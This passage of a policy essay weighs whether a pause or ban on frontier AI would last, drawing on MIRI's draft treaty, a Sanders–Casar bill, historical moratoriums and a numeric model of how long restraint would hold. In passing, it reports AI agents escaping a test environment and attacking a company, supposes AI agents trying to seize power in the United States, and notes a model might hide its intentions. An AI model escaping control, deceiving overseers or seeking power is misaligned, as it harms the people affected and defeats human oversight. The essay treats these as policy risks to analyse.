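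Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that neither six weeks nor the whole American lead would be nearly enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

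Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian governments must not get powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On the day of his second essay, OpenAI took a similar position in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people but called it "imperative" to keep building smarter systems. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

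Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If researchers need only a few extra months for each generation of models, American companies might be able to take that time without falling behind. Lifland does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more intelligent than people. If he is right, American companies would lose their lead before researchers finished the work.

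## Whether restraint would last after an AI attack

The pauses of 2026 followed break-ins and leaks, and the companies that paused decided for themselves when to resume. An AI attack, meaning serious harm from AI systems acting against human control, could kill many people and lead governments to impose a ban that companies could not end. No attack on that scale has happened, so people argue about what would follow by comparing AI with other technologies.

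### Would an attack lead to a ban?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty lists an alarming crisis or near miss among the events that could prompt governments to act quickly. It notes that governments often lack the will for a policy and then suddenly gain it.

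Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that an AI attack would lead to lasting restraint. AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company in July, yet by late September Congress had done little to rein in the industry, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

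COVID is a discouraging precedent too. The pandemic killed millions of people, and many suspected it began with a laboratory accident. In 2014 the United States had paused funding for some research that makes viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause in 2017. It did not order another broad halt until May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. One reason for the delay is that nobody could prove where the virus came from. Responsibility for an AI attack might be similarly hard to prove, because the developer could blame hackers or a careless customer, and much of the evidence would be on its own servers.

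If an AI killed thousands of people in a failed attempt to take power, the attack would be harder to dismiss. Even then, a government might withdraw only the model responsible, or write safety rules like those that followed the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Polls show that the American public is already uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Support for restraint would presumably jump after an AI attack, but polls taken before one can't show how far, or how long support would stay high once people missed the tools they had lost.

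### Why restraint might fade

AI is already valuable and its value is rising quickly, so a ban would cost more each year. Rivals would add to the pressure to lift it. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A leader who believes this will be reluctant to let another country go ahead.

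Even people who want a halt accept that one country could not maintain it alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty with commentary, estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

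Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) compares the problem of maintaining an AI pause to that of tax havens. Most governments would like every country to tax capital, but any country that keeps its rates low attracts money from the rest, so tax havens persist. Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, thinks a country would gain much more by breaking an AI pause, and might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

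AI developers could also resume work much faster than a nuclear industry could. Italy would need years to train builders and construct a reactor, but a trained AI model is a set of files that its owner can store and run again. The chips would still be in the data centers, and their owners would lose money every day the chips sat idle. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that kept its chips might be able to break the agreement quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

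The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops to a third of its previous level each year as researchers improve their methods. Their draft would let people own as many as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without inspection. At full speed, 16 of these chips would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the largest the draft allows. After four more years of progress at that rate, they could produce an equally capable model in about nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods, which makes the restraint more intrusive and harder to enforce.

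### Why it might last

A company that loses control of its AI may be among the first victims, along with its own country, whereas a factory that releases CFCs keeps the profit while the harm spreads across the whole world. AI Impacts defined its cases of resisted technology as ones in which the harm would not directly affect the actor who held back, so those cases may understate how willing people would be to restrain AI.

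The invented arms race from the section on weapons shows how much this could matter. In that example, building a weapon improved a country's position by 8 if its opponent held back and by 4 if its opponent built too. Suppose that each country that builds also creates a separate chance of a disaster that worsens each country's position by 200. Whatever their opponent does, leaders would expect to do better by holding back if they put that chance above 4%, and by building if they put it below about 2%.

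An attack would therefore matter mostly by changing what leaders believe, but they would have to draw the same lesson from it. A president who decided that the attack was one company's mistake might still estimate the risk from the next project at below 2%. Leaders' estimates of the risk could also fall again after years without another attack.

Fear of a common danger has united enemies before. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance and cites former rivals that joined forces against an urgent threat. Company leaders have also said they would accept restraint that applied to everyone. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Amodei saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, and reports that Hassabis would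 support a pause on similar terms. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met, and by November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable.

AI's dependence on computer chips makes enforcement more realistic. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips in large buildings that use a great deal of power. By Sandberg's conditions, that makes frontier training much easier to ban than software in general. Unlike CFC-11, which small factories could make secretly, advanced chips require large factories.

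This advantage applies mainly to training new frontier models. Many existing models can run on far fewer chips, and nobody can recall the open-weight ones. A limit on new frontier training would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on all AI. It would also let people keep the AI they already use, much as American utilities stopped ordering new reactors but kept the old ones running.

### What earlier pauses suggest

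In 2023 Barnett gave a 10 to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. He wrote that some moratoriums end quickly, such as scientists' voluntary halt in 1974 to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, while others become lasting bans, as with human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests.

Barnett expected an AI pause to become harder to lift over time. After Fukushima, Germany's government at first closed its older reactors for only three months, but they never reopened. The law might require companies to prove that a new model was safe, and Barnett doubted that they could do so within decades, because a model might hide its intentions. People who feared for their jobs could also defend the pause. The longer it lasted, the more computing power would be available to whoever resumed training,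 so ending the pause could produce a sudden jump in capabilities. In this argument, the risk of such a jump makes a government more afraid to lift a pause, although the unused chips also make it easier for someone to break one.

The history of nuclear testing is less encouraging than Barnett's summary. The informal moratorium of 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The 1963 treaty lasted, but it let countries keep testing underground, so they gave up little by signing, as the claim about substitutes predicts. Scientists who paused experiments on combining DNA had no comparable substitute, and they resumed within about a year under safety rules.

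Barnett did not welcome the pause he thought possible. He argued that it would delay enormous gains in wealth and medicine and that, as training got cheaper, governments could maintain it for more than a few decades only by creating something like a global police state. The Mechanize essay, which he co-wrote two years later, is more dismissive of restraint, but the two essays differ more in emphasis than in logic. Barnett had already predicted in the first that a pause would eventually fail without extreme enforcement, and the second allows for delay. Someone who read only the later essay, though, might not realize that Barnett had thought a delay of more than ten years fairly likely.

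Jeffrey Heninger, who studied several cases of resisted technology for AI Impacts, thinks a society could refrain from building AI without becoming a police state. For decades after 1978, American companies finished almost no newly ordered nuclear reactors. Regulation held back that one industry while the rest of society carried on, though someone told of this in advance might have predicted an economic collapse or a dictatorship. Heninger thinks existing institutions could restrain AI in the same way, but he adds that effective bans take deliberate effort.

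He does not claim that such restraint would be permanent. Most of his evidence comes from global pauses of about 50 years. He considers this evidence useful for thinking about a 100-year pause but much less useful for a 1,000-year one. He suggests that an institution would have to persuade each new generation that it was worth keeping to last that long, which a police state might do badly.

Heninger and Barnett disagree most directly about progress during a pause. Barnett calculated that even if a ban raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000%, the usual improvements might cancel the increase within about a decade. He added that better training methods were cutting the cost even faster. Heninger expects progress on those methods to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talented researchers move to other industries. He also doubts that the work would move abroad. Russia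 and China approved COVID vaccines before Western countries did, but the Western vaccines were more effective, which he attributes to the strength of Western medical research.

That argument was stronger in 2023. Chinese developers now release models only months behind the best American ones, so a ban in the United States alone would not remove the main center of competing research. Heninger's sample also consists of technologies that people resisted, so it cannot show how often such resistance fails. It includes proposals such as cloning the most effective soldiers, which would have taken decades to produce benefits. Market conditions had already stopped reactor orders in 1978, so regulation had less effect than he claims.

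Heninger's distinction between inventing and copying is more useful. North Korea could build nuclear weapons partly because others had shown they worked, but he thinks few countries that defy international rules could have invented them. If he is right, restraint on models nobody has built should last longer than restraint on models many people have already used or downloaded.

### What the proposals would give up

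Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the MIRI draft would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses.

The agreement is also meant to limit the losses. People could keep using existing models, and inspectors could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. These exceptions resemble the exemption for CFC inhalers, but the limit on ordinary training is strict, at a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading open-weight model released in 2024. Developers could make only small changes to models they had trained before the agreement, so those models would gradually become outdated.

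The agreement would have no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and experts agreed that their methods worked. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its large collections of AI chips or hand them over. By contrast, Finland left the mine treaty after six months and was free to order mines. This exit rule for AI would remove much of the advantage of stored models and idle chips, if governments could enforce it against a large country. Heavy sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons.

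U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. ABC News gives the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

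Roll Call reported that Casar answered the concern about lost value by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the country could lose much more value than that suggests because of how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator might decide that some models already on sale meet that test. Roll Call adds that the bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people. If officials read these terms broadly, the bill could take away much of today's AI, which it was supposed to spare.

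The bill's pause would have no fixed end date either. It would last until the new department was ready, so opponents of AI could prolong it by delaying the rules or the department's budget. Barnett expected a temporary pause to become indefinite in a similar way.

An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Existing models and data centers could keep running, so users would lose nothing at first. But as demand grew, users would compete for limited computing power and pay more for it. Companies could also train new models in their existing data centers, so the bill might raise prices without preventing the next dangerous model.

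### A failed takeover in numbers

The duration formula from the first section can compare a ban on all AI with a limit on new frontier training. Every number here is an assumption. Suppose AI agents try to seize power in the United States and kill 50,000 people before they fail. The formula depends on what people expect to happen next, so it excludes those deaths, which no ban can undo.

Suppose Americans then see a 5% chance each year of another attempt, which would kill five million people. That is an expected 250,000 deaths a year. At the $7.9 million per death that Jarvis and colleagues used for Germany, the perceived danger H0 is about $2 trillion a year. It fades at a rate d of 0.1. AI is worth $300 billion a year to the country at the start, and without restraint its value would grow at a rate g of 0.4, or about 49% a year. For a ban on all AI, in billions of dollars, the formula gives

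T = ln(2,000/300) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 3.8 years

The formula cannot handle the limit on new frontier training, because the limit costs nothing on the first day, but restraint still ends when the cost equals the perceived danger. Suppose the value of existing models keeps growing at a rate of 0.1, much as in the earlier example of a freeze. The cost of the limit is then the difference between what AI would have been worth and what the existing models are worth:

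2,000 · e^(−0.1T) = 300 · (e^(0.4T) − e^(0.1T))

Trial and error gives a T of 4.4 years, only about seven months longer than the ban. The next table changes one assumption at a time by a factor of two.

| Change | Ban on all AI, years | Limit on new frontier training, years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Fear fades half as fast (d = 0.05) | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| The danger seems twice as great | 5.2 | 5.6 |
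| AI is worth half as much at the start | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| AI's value without restraint grows half as fast (g = 0.2) | 6.3 | 8.2 |

The growth rate matters most, especially for the limit on training, but forecasters know less about it than about any of the other numbers. At a rate of 0.4, AI would be worth almost $1.4 trillion a year to the country by the time the ban ended. If AI's value stopped growing on the day of the attack, the ban would last 19 years.

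The calculation may underestimate how long a limit on training would last, because people rarely miss benefits they have never had. If the public noticed only a tenth of the benefits it was giving up, the limit would last 8.6 years. Those benefits would be harder to notice under a worldwide limit than if a rival country kept training and released products that showed what better models could do.

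The calculation also assumes that both measures remove all of the danger. A limit on training would not remove the models that carried out the attack, so governments would have to withdraw those separately. If the limit removed only half of the danger, it would last 3.3 years, less time than the full ban.
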